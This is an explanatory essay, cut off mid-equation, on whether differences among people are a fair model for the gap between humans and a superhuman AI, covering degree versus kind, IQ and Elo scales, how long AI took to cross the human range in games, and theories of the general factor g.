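# Could a less capable human serve as a model for a superhuman AI, and does intelligence differ in kind or in degree?

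## What does it mean for minds to differ in degree or in kind?

A superhuman AI is an AI system that is better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and nobody can give a direct example of an idea that no human could have had, so people tend to reason about such systems by analogy, usually to the differences between people. Some people learn faster, remember more and solve harder problems than others. According to the analogy, a human would compare to a superhuman AI the way a less capable person compares to a more capable one.

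The analogy works if people and machines differ only in degree, meaning that one has more of an ability the other also has. They differ in kind if more of the same ability would not close the gap. Evidence from psychology, biology and tests of AI systems bears on which difference separates people from a superhuman AI. But much of the disagreement is about words, because writers use the analogy for different purposes and mean at least three things by "in kind".

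### Picture, recipe, experiment

Often the analogy only illustrates how large the gap might be. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, draws the scale of intelligence as it looks in everyday life, a horizontal line from "village idiot" to Einstein. He then redraws it with a mouse and a chimpanzee added. All four now sit close together near the left end, with plenty of room for machines to the right. The second drawing corrects the distances in the first, but both place intelligence on a single line. Kevin Kelly, in his blog The Technium, calls the assumption that intelligence fits on such a line the most common misconception about AI, and he names the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an example. If Kelly is right, we can't compare a machine's intelligence with ours by placing both on a line.

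The analogy can also describe a way to get from an ordinary human mind to a superhuman one, by running the mind a thousand times faster or making a thousand copies that work together. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes a related approach, starting from research on human expertise and asking how far a machine could improve on it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, list advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power, including faster processing, a larger working memory and exact copying, memories included. This version of the analogy doesn't require all minds to fall on a single scale of ability, but it does assume that more time, copies or memory can supply whatever ordinary minds lack.

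Researchers can also use the analogy as an experiment. No superhuman AI exists for people to supervise, but researchers can study a weak supervisor, meaning a person or model that must judge or train a system more capable than itself, and treat the result as a preview. This relies on the hope that whatever happens across a small gap in capability also happens across a large one.

Even if minds cannot all be ranked on a single scale, people can still be clearly ranked on one task, such as finding errors in computer code. A researcher could therefore learn something by watching novices check experts' work on that task.

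### What "in kind" can mean

In *Intellect*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) gives the standard definitions. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have a backbone and invertebrates don't. One such property is enough, though more would make the conclusion more secure. Things that differ in kind in one respect can also differ in degree in others, so listing many things that people and another creature both do, even if one does them better, doesn't refute the claim that they differ in kind.

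On this definition, differences in kind are easy to find. In *Identity and "The Difference"*, a commentary on an earlier book by Adler, Economos (1968) points out that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. She adds that unless we restrict which properties count, every individual differs in kind from every other just by being that individual. So saying that an AI "differs in kind" from people conveys very little unless we also say which property we mean and why it matters.

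Adler also distinguishes superficial differences in kind from radical ones. A difference in kind is superficial when an underlying difference in degree explains it. Ice, water and steam behave quite differently, for example, but they are the same molecules moving at different speeds. Economos describes this in terms of a threshold: one thing has a graded quantity P above a critical value c, another has P below c, and this explains why the first has some further property Q and the second has no Q at all. A difference in kind is radical when no such threshold explains it. Adler thinks that the human intellect probably sets people apart radically, but he allows that many differences in behaviour between people and animals might come only from the size and complexity of the brain, in which case they would be superficial.

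The same could hold for machines. If a model can suddenly do something new because its developers trained it with more computing power, its abilities differ in kind from its predecessor's, but the underlying change is one of degree. That doesn't guarantee that a less capable human is a good model for a superhuman AI, just as someone who has only handled ice would learn little about steam from hearing that both are made of the same molecules.

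Adler's definition of a difference in kind covers only cases where one mind lacks an ability that the other has. People who say that AI differs from us in kind often mean instead that it gets similar results by a different mechanism, or that AI and humans are each better at some things. Two minds can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others, as simple examples show.

- **A missing ability.** Of two pupils who are otherwise equal, one has learned to read and the other has not. No amount of extra skill at listening amounts to reading. Yet they have the same sort of brain, and the reader is plainly ahead.
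- **A different mechanism.** A person with pencil and paper and a pocket calculator both multiply, and they get the same answers by processes that have almost nothing in common. Neither lacks the ability, and on multiplication the calculator is simply better.
- **Crossing profiles.** One sister has the larger vocabulary, the other is better at rotating shapes in her head. Both have both abilities, and their brains work alike, but there is no answer to which of them is ahead overall until someone decides how much each ability counts.

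A few terms help describe the sisters' case. A mind's capability profile lists its levels on many separate abilities. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability compared and better on some. If each is better on some abilities, their profiles cross and neither dominates. Human and machine profiles have long crossed. Majumdar (2026) observes in *The Relativity of AGI* that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a computer, but easily handle the unstated meanings of ordinary conversation. A jagged profile is far above human level on some abilities and below it on others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adopts the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" for AI systems with such profiles, along with her objection to the idea that AI must climb steadily from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence.

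Each sense of a difference in kind mostly causes problems for a different use of the analogy. A missing ability is a problem for the recipe, because speeding up a mind that can't do something only makes it fail sooner. Crossing profiles are a problem for the picture, because two minds can't be ranked on a single line if each is better at different things. A different mechanism is mainly a problem for the experiment, because a supervisor who has learned how people go wrong may overlook the mistakes of a system that goes wrong in other ways.

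Comparing the mechanisms of two minds also involves design distance, which is how much the structure of one would have to change to produce the other. This can be very different from the gap in their performance. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that the smartest people need not have better-designed brains, since their brains could be better instances of the same design. Some instances may be better than others partly because of mutation load, the number of slightly harmful genetic variants a person carries. If mutation load explains even part of the difference, two people can achieve very different things with brains of nearly the same design, and the gap in achievement is a poor guide to how hard it would be to engineer a mind that closes it.

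### What a scale allows

"A is to B as C is to D" is partly a claim about measurement. It might mean that two differences are equal, as 8 − 6 equals 4 − 2, or that two ratios are equal, as 8/4 equals 6/3. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gives both examples in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), where he sorts scales by which of these comparisons they support. His test is how far one can change the numbers without spoiling the scale.

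| Scale | What the numbers fix | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of steps | x′ = ax + b | Temperature in Centigrade |
| Ratio | Order, steps and a true zero | x′ = ax | Length |

An ordinal scale gives only the order, so three minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 50 and 51. That would make the second step much smaller than the first, though the minerals have not changed. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30, though 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. If the analogy claims that the gaps are equal, it needs at least an interval scale. An ordinal scale can only show that the able person ranks above the less able one and the AI above both.

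Experts disagree about what type of scale intelligence is measured on. Stevens held that psychologists usefully assess it on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. He seems to have remained unsure, since a 1959 table of his, adapted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark. The test vendor RIOT IQ (2025) is more definite, claiming that the difference in intelligence between scores of 80 and 90 is the same as between 110 and 120, though it agrees that ratios of scores are meaningless. This equality comes partly from how tests are scored. Test makers convert raw scores to fit a bell curve, so ten points are the same distance along the curve wherever one starts, but that does not show that they represent the same amount of ability.

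Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, wrote that it gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" and was not a measure in the strict sense. Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the quoted phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, interprets the hierarchy as a heterogeneous order, a real order whose steps differ in quality. Lengths, by contrast, differ only in amount. Prisons can be more or less secure, but a wall may well make the difference at one level and something quite unlike a wall at the next. One prison would then be more secure than another, but there would be no unit for measuring security.

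Michell argues more convincingly that the steps between levels of intelligence could differ in quality than that they do, and most people who build tests assume they don't. The possibility still matters for the analogy because minds could then differ in both degree and kind. There might be a true ranking of minds in which each step up consists of something new. Anyone who wants to extend the ranking past its known top has to show that the next step resembles the last one.

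### Why IQ stops where people stop

The familiar example of such a scale is IQ. It began as a ratio, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. Modern tests work differently. The makers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15, and convert every raw score into a position relative to that sample:

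IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. An IQ is thus a kind of rank within a human population.

For a score of 145, z is 3. On the normal curve about 1 person in 740 scores that high, as the table in Life Architect's *Visualising brightness* shows, so every large town has some. For a score of 200, z is 6.67, and the psychologist Russell Warne, in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean*, puts the expected rarity at about 1 in 76 billion people, which is roughly nine times the number alive. No test has norms near that level, and evidence becomes scarce well below it. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 180 Mean* reports that of the 2,200 children in the sample behind the WISC-V, a standard test for children, only 16 had any composite score of 150 or higher. Rarity figures for scores far above 150 come from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from test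 data.

A machine does not belong to the sample of people used to define IQ scores. It can take the test, and someone can look up how few people would have matched its raw score. But if two systems both answer every question correctly, the test cannot separate them, even if one is vastly more capable. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that the general factor (g) summarises statistically, and this is why a single score is informative about a person. We can't assume that the pattern holds for machines, so a high score doesn't have the same implications for them. "An AI with an IQ of 1,000" would be 60 standard deviations of 15 points above the average of 100, but there is no population that gives this number meaning. The reference group changes even among humans. Raw scores rose by the equivalent of around three IQ points a decade through much of the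 twentieth century, and test makers kept resetting the average to 100.

### Human level, and whose

Definitions of advanced AI also measure it against people. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. They suggest it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. "Superhuman AI" is a looser term because it doesn't specify whether the people it outperforms work alone or in organisations. It also differs from being superhuman at a single task, which Go programs achieved a decade ago.

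In late 2026, the abilities of AI systems are uneven. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Among the year's results, they list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks already, so AI may never pass through a stage where it resembles an ordinary person.

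"Human level" is vague. Majumdar objects that people vary so much by culture, schooling and access to tools that "human" names no fixed standard. Genewein and colleagues partly concede this. Textbooks and better tools keep making people more capable, which moves the threshold, so their bar for superintelligence specifies the technology of 2010. The median is also an odd standard. The median adult cannot read an X-ray or translate Finnish, so a system could match the human median on those tasks without being able to do them. The choice of standard matters more when the human range (the spread of performance between the least and most able people) is wide, because a system can then be far better than most people and still far worse than the best.

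## How wide is the range of human ability beside that of animals and machines?

Anyone who imagines a superhuman AI by thinking of a very clever person is using the range of human ability to judge how far the AI will be from us. If that range is tiny compared with the differences between species, or with the room above the best people, the AI will be much further from us than the comparison suggests. If the range is wide, the distance between a struggling student and a great physicist may be a fair guide to the distance between us and the AI. Much of the argument about the size of this range has been over Yudkowsky's diagram.

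### Where to put Einstein

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky puts the "village idiot" and Einstein so close together on his line because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He regards any genetic differences between them as minor adjustments to the same brain design, and adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart.

The long empty stretch to the right of Einstein needs a separate argument, since two points can be close together at the top of a scale as easily as at the bottom. Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for quarrelling over the meat, so they do physics very inefficiently. A brain with trillions of synapses needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, and nobody comes near that.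 This makes it plausible that a mind could be more intelligent than Einstein, but it doesn't establish how much more. For the far right of the line, Yudkowsky suggests a planet-sized computer and other minds from science fiction, though he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit. He told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong, and that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had read about planet-sized minds from the age of twelve. That explanation isn't very satisfying, because someone could have read the same novels and still think that Einstein solved problems most people could never have solved, and that a scale of intelligence should reflect this.

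Yudkowsky's diagram compares minds, and Bostrom used the same picture to forecast how long engineers will take to get from one point to the next. In a 2015 TED talk, quoted at length in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), he described many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the "village idiot". He said that "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station" and that AI would be beyond Ed Witten, a physicist he used in place of Einstein, a few moments after reaching the village idiot.

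Some people who worked beside exceptional minds have sided with Hofstadter. The best-known example is Hans Bethe, who directed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos and commented on the mathematician John von Neumann. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), published in *Life* magazine the month von Neumann died, quotes Bethe as having "sometimes wondered whether a brain like Von Neumann's" might indicate "a species superior to that of man". Bethe later put this more strongly. The jacket of Norman Macrae's biography, reproduced in *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?*, quotes Bethe as having "always thought" that von Neumann's brain put him in a new species.

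This is an admirer's testimony, first in an obituary and then in a blurb, and Bethe measured nothing. It carries some weight because Bethe was himself near the top of the human range and still felt that the gap above him was enormous. But Yudkowsky would expect that, because people spend their lives comparing themselves with other people, so they notice human-sized differences and find them large. The article also has evidence against a simple ranking at the top. A colleague who had worked with both Einstein and von Neumann told Blair that Einstein was slow and would think about something for years, while von Neumann was extremely fast and solved a problem either immediately or not at all. If so, it isn't obvious which of the two belongs further to the right.

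### Rocket cars

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, thinks it is wrong to infer fast progress from similar brains. To see why, it helps to separate design distance from two other measures that the diagram combines with it. Performance is how well a mind does tasks that people care about, and development effort is how hard it is to build a machine that reaches a given level of performance.

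Yudkowsky's point about shared brain parts is about how far apart minds are in design. Hofstadter's objection makes most sense as a point about performance, so he and Yudkowsky could both be right. Bostrom's timetable is about how much work development takes, so it also needs the premise that an engineer who can build one mind can soon build another with nearly the same design.

Grace disputes that premise with an analogy in her article for AI Impacts. You have a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are also building your own car, which is still slower than all of them. Because the cars in the yard are so alike, you conclude that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be going very fast. But a slow car in the yard may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair because nearly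 all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. Your car contains none of that work, so getting it to the same speed might take two centuries.

The least able people may be like the rocket car with the broken tank. If they differ from the most able mainly through small faults, such as harmful mutations, people's abilities would vary however hard it was to design a better mind, so we can't use that variation to judge how hard the design problem is. Grace gives the extreme example of dead people's brains, which can closely resemble living brains in structure. Machines matched the performance of the dead long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that they were about to overtake the living.

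One reader objected that a dead brain lacks what matters most, the movement of electrical impulses. Grace agreed and said her point was that two brains can look alike in structure but differ in whatever makes one of them work. The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is by definition the best that anyone has designed. With so much effort going into the field, she said, it would be strange if a good design existed only in broken copies that were easy to fix.

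That was a reasonable reply in 2015, but it looks weaker now. Developers have since made language models far more capable, in large part by training broadly similar designs on more data with more computing power. Those designs could perform much better without being replaced, even though they weren't exactly broken. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* allows for this possibility, noting that if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest large gains from scaling up a mind.

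Even so, Grace's main point holds. The similarity of human brains gives us no good reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly. It gives us no reason to expect a slow crossing either. To judge the speed, Grace's group looked at how much people differ in performance and how long machines have taken to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

### Ten times the output

AI Impacts cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers reportedly vary about as much, though some dispute this. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Even in running, where everyone has the same basic body plan, the fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners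 over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

These comparisons mostly leave out people who never entered the field, so they probably understate the full range. But they may also overstate differences in ability, because they measure output, and output can vary more than ability does. Suppose that publishing research takes four steps, say choosing a problem, solving it, writing it up and getting it accepted, and that the advantages at each step multiply. Someone 1.8 times as good at every step would then publish about ten times as much, since 1.8⁴ is roughly 10.5. AI Impacts also allows that much of the spread could come from learned skill or from things other than thinking.

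It is also hard to say how large these differences are without a point of comparison. Nobody knows how far a chimpanzee is from publishing a physics paper, or how the best possible mathematician would score on a harder Putnam exam. To make that kind of comparison, we need a task on which people and machines get the same kind of rating.

### Chess in numbers

Chess comes closest. In the Elo system each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the results of their games. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If the opponent's rating is higher by d, a player's expected score per game is

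E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players have d = 0 and expect half a point each. A player who is 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 0.09.

In online arguments about Yudkowsky's diagram, people have used rough ratings of 3620 for a leading chess program (Stockfish 15), 2850 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player on record, and 1000 for the median person who plays chess. The formula then gives the following:

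| Weaker player against stronger | Gap in ratings | Expected score per game | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen against the program | 770 | 0.0117 | 1 point in 85 games |
| Median player against Carlsen | 1850 | 0.0000237 | 1 point in 42,000 games |

The rating gap between the median player and Carlsen is 2.4 times the gap between Carlsen and the program. This looks much more like Hofstadter's line than Yudkowsky's, since the best human is most of the way along the range that human and machine players have reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) cites a higher estimate of 1500 for the average player, but even that leaves a gap of 1350 points to Carlsen, well above the 770 between Carlsen and the program.

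A bigger worry is that the ratings of people and programs come from different pools. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a closed group of players would change none of its predictions. The international chess federation rates people from games against people, while the lists for programs rest mainly on games between programs. Putting both on one scale requires games between people and programs, and top players and top programs have played few serious ones. Still, the program would need a rating of 4700 on the human scale to be as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above the median player, so the adjustment between the two scales would have to be off by more than a thousand points.

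The estimate that a median player would score one point in 42,000 games against Carlsen was calculated by chaining together many smaller differences, not observed directly. It assumes that the odds multiply. If A scores ten points for each of B's, and B scores ten for each of C's, then A should score a hundred for each of C's. Real players' results probably depart from this pattern when the gaps are very large.

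The choice of units matters even more. Instead of using rating points, we could place each player on a line by how many points they would score for each point the median player scored. The median player is then at 1, Carlsen at about 42,000 and the program at about 3.5 million. Carlsen is now only about 1 per cent of the way from the median player to the program, which again fits Yudkowsky's picture, although no game result has changed.

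It is reasonable to prefer rating points to odds, because rating differences add up like distances along a line, whereas odds multiply. A 100-point lead also gives the stronger player the same expected score, 64 per cent, anywhere on the scale. But two rating gaps that give the same chance of winning need not represent the same amount of understanding, and they certainly don't represent the same development effort. So Elo gives Hofstadter a good case in chess, as long as performance means winning games.

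Chess may also leave less room for improvement than other tasks. A perfect player of a finite game can't be improved on, except at exploiting the mistakes of weaker opponents. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer worked out how either side can force a draw in draughts from the starting position, so even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. If chess has a similar limit, Carlsen may be close to the program partly because little improvement is possible beyond his level. Nobody has found that limit, and programs were still gaining points in 2020. We know even less about the best possible performance at designing a drug or writing a large program. In mental arithmetic, far better performance than ours is clearly possible, since even a cheap calculator is so far ahead of a prodigy that the difference between the prodigy and a schoolchild is negligible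 by comparison.

### Decades at the board

If human abilities fill only a narrow band, machines ought to pass through it quickly. In games they didn't. AI Impacts dates the entry of chess programs into the human range to 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein may have played at a rating of about 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's best of 2851. (Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.)

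| Game | Program at beginner level | Program at the level of the best people | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956, 1961 at the latest | 1994 | about 38, and at least 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |

The later dates are more reliable than the earlier ones. The chess rating for 1957 comes from a graph with no stated source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Early Go programs didn't enter tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the start date.

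The earliest and latest dates for draughts are both questionable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and describes them as somewhat unreliable. IBM promoted an early win by Arthur Samuel's program as a victory over one of the country's foremost players, but the opponent's tournament results never justified that description. In 1994, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and won the title only because Tinsley withdrew with cancer.

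Korzekwa (2020) labels the level AI reached in 2018 at StarCraft, a strategy video game, as superhuman, while AI Impacts (2020) describes it as high professional level. None of these problems is large enough to reduce a span of decades to months.

The rate at which chess programs improved didn't change noticeably when they passed the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1631 for the top program of 1984. Combined with the figures from AI Impacts, this means that top programs gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 until Rybka passed Kasparov, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020.

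The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's figures. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* he tries several ways to reconcile them. One is that people can use only a small part of their brainpower for chess. He imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game. The calculator works, but at a tiny fraction of the computer's speed. Perhaps poor chess players are similarly limited, while good ones have found a way to use more of their brainpower. If so, the human range would be this wide only in tasks that evolution never prepared us for. But driving depends on seeing objects and moving around them, which evolution did prepare us for, and Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the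 best.

Alexander also considers whether a picture like Hofstadter's is correct. Suppose that on a scale for all animals a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the "village idiot" 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Then even the least able person is far ahead of a chimpanzee, and most of the distance from mouse to Einstein lies within the human range. He compares this to whales, which differ from one another in size by more than a bacterium differs from an elephant. If this is right, machines improving at a steady rate will need a long time to get past us. That would be only partly reassuring, because evolution covered the same distance quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

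The way people choose games may explain at least some of the long crossings. People keep playing games that separate good players from bad ones, and drop those that everyone plays equally well. A successful board game is therefore likely to have a wide range of human ability. It also has almost nothing below that range, because animals don't play chess, and the first complete chess program apparently started at about the level of a human beginner. So we can use chess to measure how far apart people are at chess, but not to compare that distance with the one between a mouse and a person.

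### Language models cross faster

Some early programs crossed the human range in years rather than decades. AI Impacts found that programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. Grace's group had warned that board games might be unusual, and later results from language models seem to support that warning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes recent tests on which models went from performing poorly to beating human subjects, often experts, within a short period. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That score was above the expert baseline and followed a gain of 48.9 percentage points in one year.

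This record supports Bostrom on speed. Progress in chess and Go suggested that models would take a generation to go from poor student to expert, but on many written tests they took a year or two. That doesn't show that the range of human performance is narrow, because models cross it faster when more people, money and computing power go into developing them. Even in chess, faster hardware accounted for part of the progress. The top program of 1984 ran on a 4-megahertz processor, and the one that passed human players in 2005 ran at 1,200 megahertz. Language models also learn from text written by people of all abilities, including experts, so they may not have to pass through the intermediate stages as early chess programs did.

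It also matters which people are in the comparison. For example, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing difficult published cases, but the doctors were generalists who could not look anything up, and the result comes from a preprint by the AI's vendor. A system can outperform those doctors and still be much worse than a specialist who can look things up.

In programming contests, AI can move quickly through most of the range of human ability and still take a long time to pass the best people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that in 2025 only about 200 active users of the contest site Codeforces still had a higher rating than the best AI coders. But a single rating can hide how much a model's performance varies from problem to problem. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on longer contests, in which programmers look for the best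 solution they can find because a perfect one is out of practical reach. OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating between 2050 and 2150. People with ratings in that band perform at a level of 1600 or better on 56.2 per cent of problems. The model did so on only 32.5 per cent, about the same as people rated 1600 to 1700. It had reached its rating by doing very well on some problems and poorly on many others, so whether it had passed a 1700-rated programmer depends on whether one compares their ratings or their typical results.

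This resembles another of Alexander's suggestions, that machines that seem to stay at a human level for years are far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others. He thought this was certainly true to some extent, but still found it surprising that the average so often fell within the human range.

In housework, by contrast, the human range is narrow. Nearly every healthy adult can load a dishwasher or fold a shirt, and the best people are not far better at it than the rest. On Bostrom's timetable, machines should therefore pass through that range almost at once after they reach it. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists household tasks among those where people still have the advantage over robots in 2026, decades after programs started beating people at draughts.

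## Why do some people do better than others on almost every mental test?

Contest scores and chess ratings measure how far apart people are at a task, but not why they differ. For the analogy with a superhuman AI, the cause matters as much as the size of the gap. If the most able people have more of one general resource, we can at least imagine a machine with even more of it. But if the least able people mainly have more faults, like the slow rocket cars, repairing those faults only reproduces a design that already exists.

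In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which started the search for a general resource. This tendency appears even when the tests seem to have nothing in common.

### From a table of correlations to one factor

Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, r. It is 1 if people's relative positions on two tests match exactly, 0 if the score on one doesn't help predict the score on the other, and negative if people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll checked Spearman's finding by reanalysing more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. The tests correlated positively in all of them.

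The pattern has exceptions. *g versus c* notes that correlations between single questions in IQ tests are often low, zero or negative. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* describes a set of tasks in which fewer than half of the pairs had a correlation of at least 0.1. The researchers expected this, because they had included tasks unlikely to depend much on general reasoning. So the pattern is firm for the tests psychologists usually put together, but less so for other mental tasks someone might invent.

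To extract the general factor (g) from a table of correlations, researchers give each test one number, its loading, which is how closely scores on the test follow g. The rest of a score comes from skills specific to the test and from luck. If g is the only thing that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, has an invented example with six tests, of which these are four:

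| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

A researcher knows the correlations and wants the loadings. Three tests are enough to find one:

a₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃ = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

so a₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the other tests. Test 1 and test 4 should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and they do, although that number played no part in finding the loading of test 1. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores (the variance) that g accounts for. Thomson's remaining two tests have loadings of 0.5 and 0.4, and over all six the average share is 45 per cent.

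Real tables never fit this well. Tests of memory correlate more with each other than with tests of vocabulary, so researchers add narrower factors below g and use a computer to find the loadings that fit best. In Carroll's studies, the general component accounted for around 40 per cent of the variance. If the same people take two quite different sets of tests, they rank in much the same order on both versions of g. The differences between people also last. According to Deary and colleagues, scores at age 11 have a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about age 80.

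All this makes g a dependable summary, but it doesn't show what g is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that others have proposed mental speed. Either would be the kind of single resource the analogy requires.

### Many causes that look like one

Godfrey Thomson thought Spearman did not need to posit a single cause. He proposed that the mind is made of many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. They might be links between neurons, bits of knowledge or habits of thought. Each person has only some of the bonds. Each test draws on a random sample of all the bonds, and a person's score depends on how many bonds in that sample they have.

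Suppose there are 1,000 elements. One test draws on a fraction p = 0.5 of them, which is 500, and another on q = 0.32, which is 320. By chance we should expect them to share 0.5 × 0.32 × 1,000 = 160. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq) = 160 / 400 = 0.4

Spearman's model gives the same answer if the loadings are √0.5 and √0.32, or about 0.71 and 0.57. If we add a third test that draws on a fifth of the elements, it correlates with the first two at 0.32 and 0.25. According to Spearman's formula, g then accounts for half the variance in the first test. But this mind contains no g, and the half is actually the fraction of elements that the first test uses.

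Thomson concluded that such tables are neat because the mind has so little fixed structure that any of its elements can combine for any task. He noticed that adults' results tended to need more factors than children's, and suggested that education and work impose a structure that young minds lack.

Thomson's model seems to imply that if two tests correlate at 0.75, each uses about three quarters of the mind. He replied that similar tests may draw on the same smaller pool, such as the simpler patterns of thought that everyone can form.

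Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, considers the whole theory empty. He argues that an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has divided g into pieces and renamed the loadings. Chance alone doesn't produce the pattern either, since one must first assume that each test draws on a certain fraction of the elements. Tredoux also asks what organises the elements so that they don't all work on the same part of a problem. Hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, and extra elements don't help until something puts the steps in order.

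The last point is a real gap in Thomson's theory as an account of how people think. The complaint about renaming is less damaging, because if the two models are the same mathematics under different names, we can't use correlations to tell whether g is one thing or many. *Measuring mental capacity* calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, though they describe the brain in radically different ways. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a test that looks beyond correlations, though this is a proposal rather than a result. If there are only a few factors, people's expected scores on many tests must lie on a flat surface with few dimensions, but if there are a large number of elements, they may not.

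Thomson's elements don't influence one another, but in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a theory, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary follows more of what the arithmetic teacher says, and practice at arithmetic may in turn help with reasoning. Each ability has its own limit, but growth in one raises the level that the others can reach. Partly in response, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn returned to Thomson's idea in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009).

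As an illustration, take two abilities with separate limits K₁ and K₂, and let each gain 0.2 points for every point of the other. When growth stops,

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁

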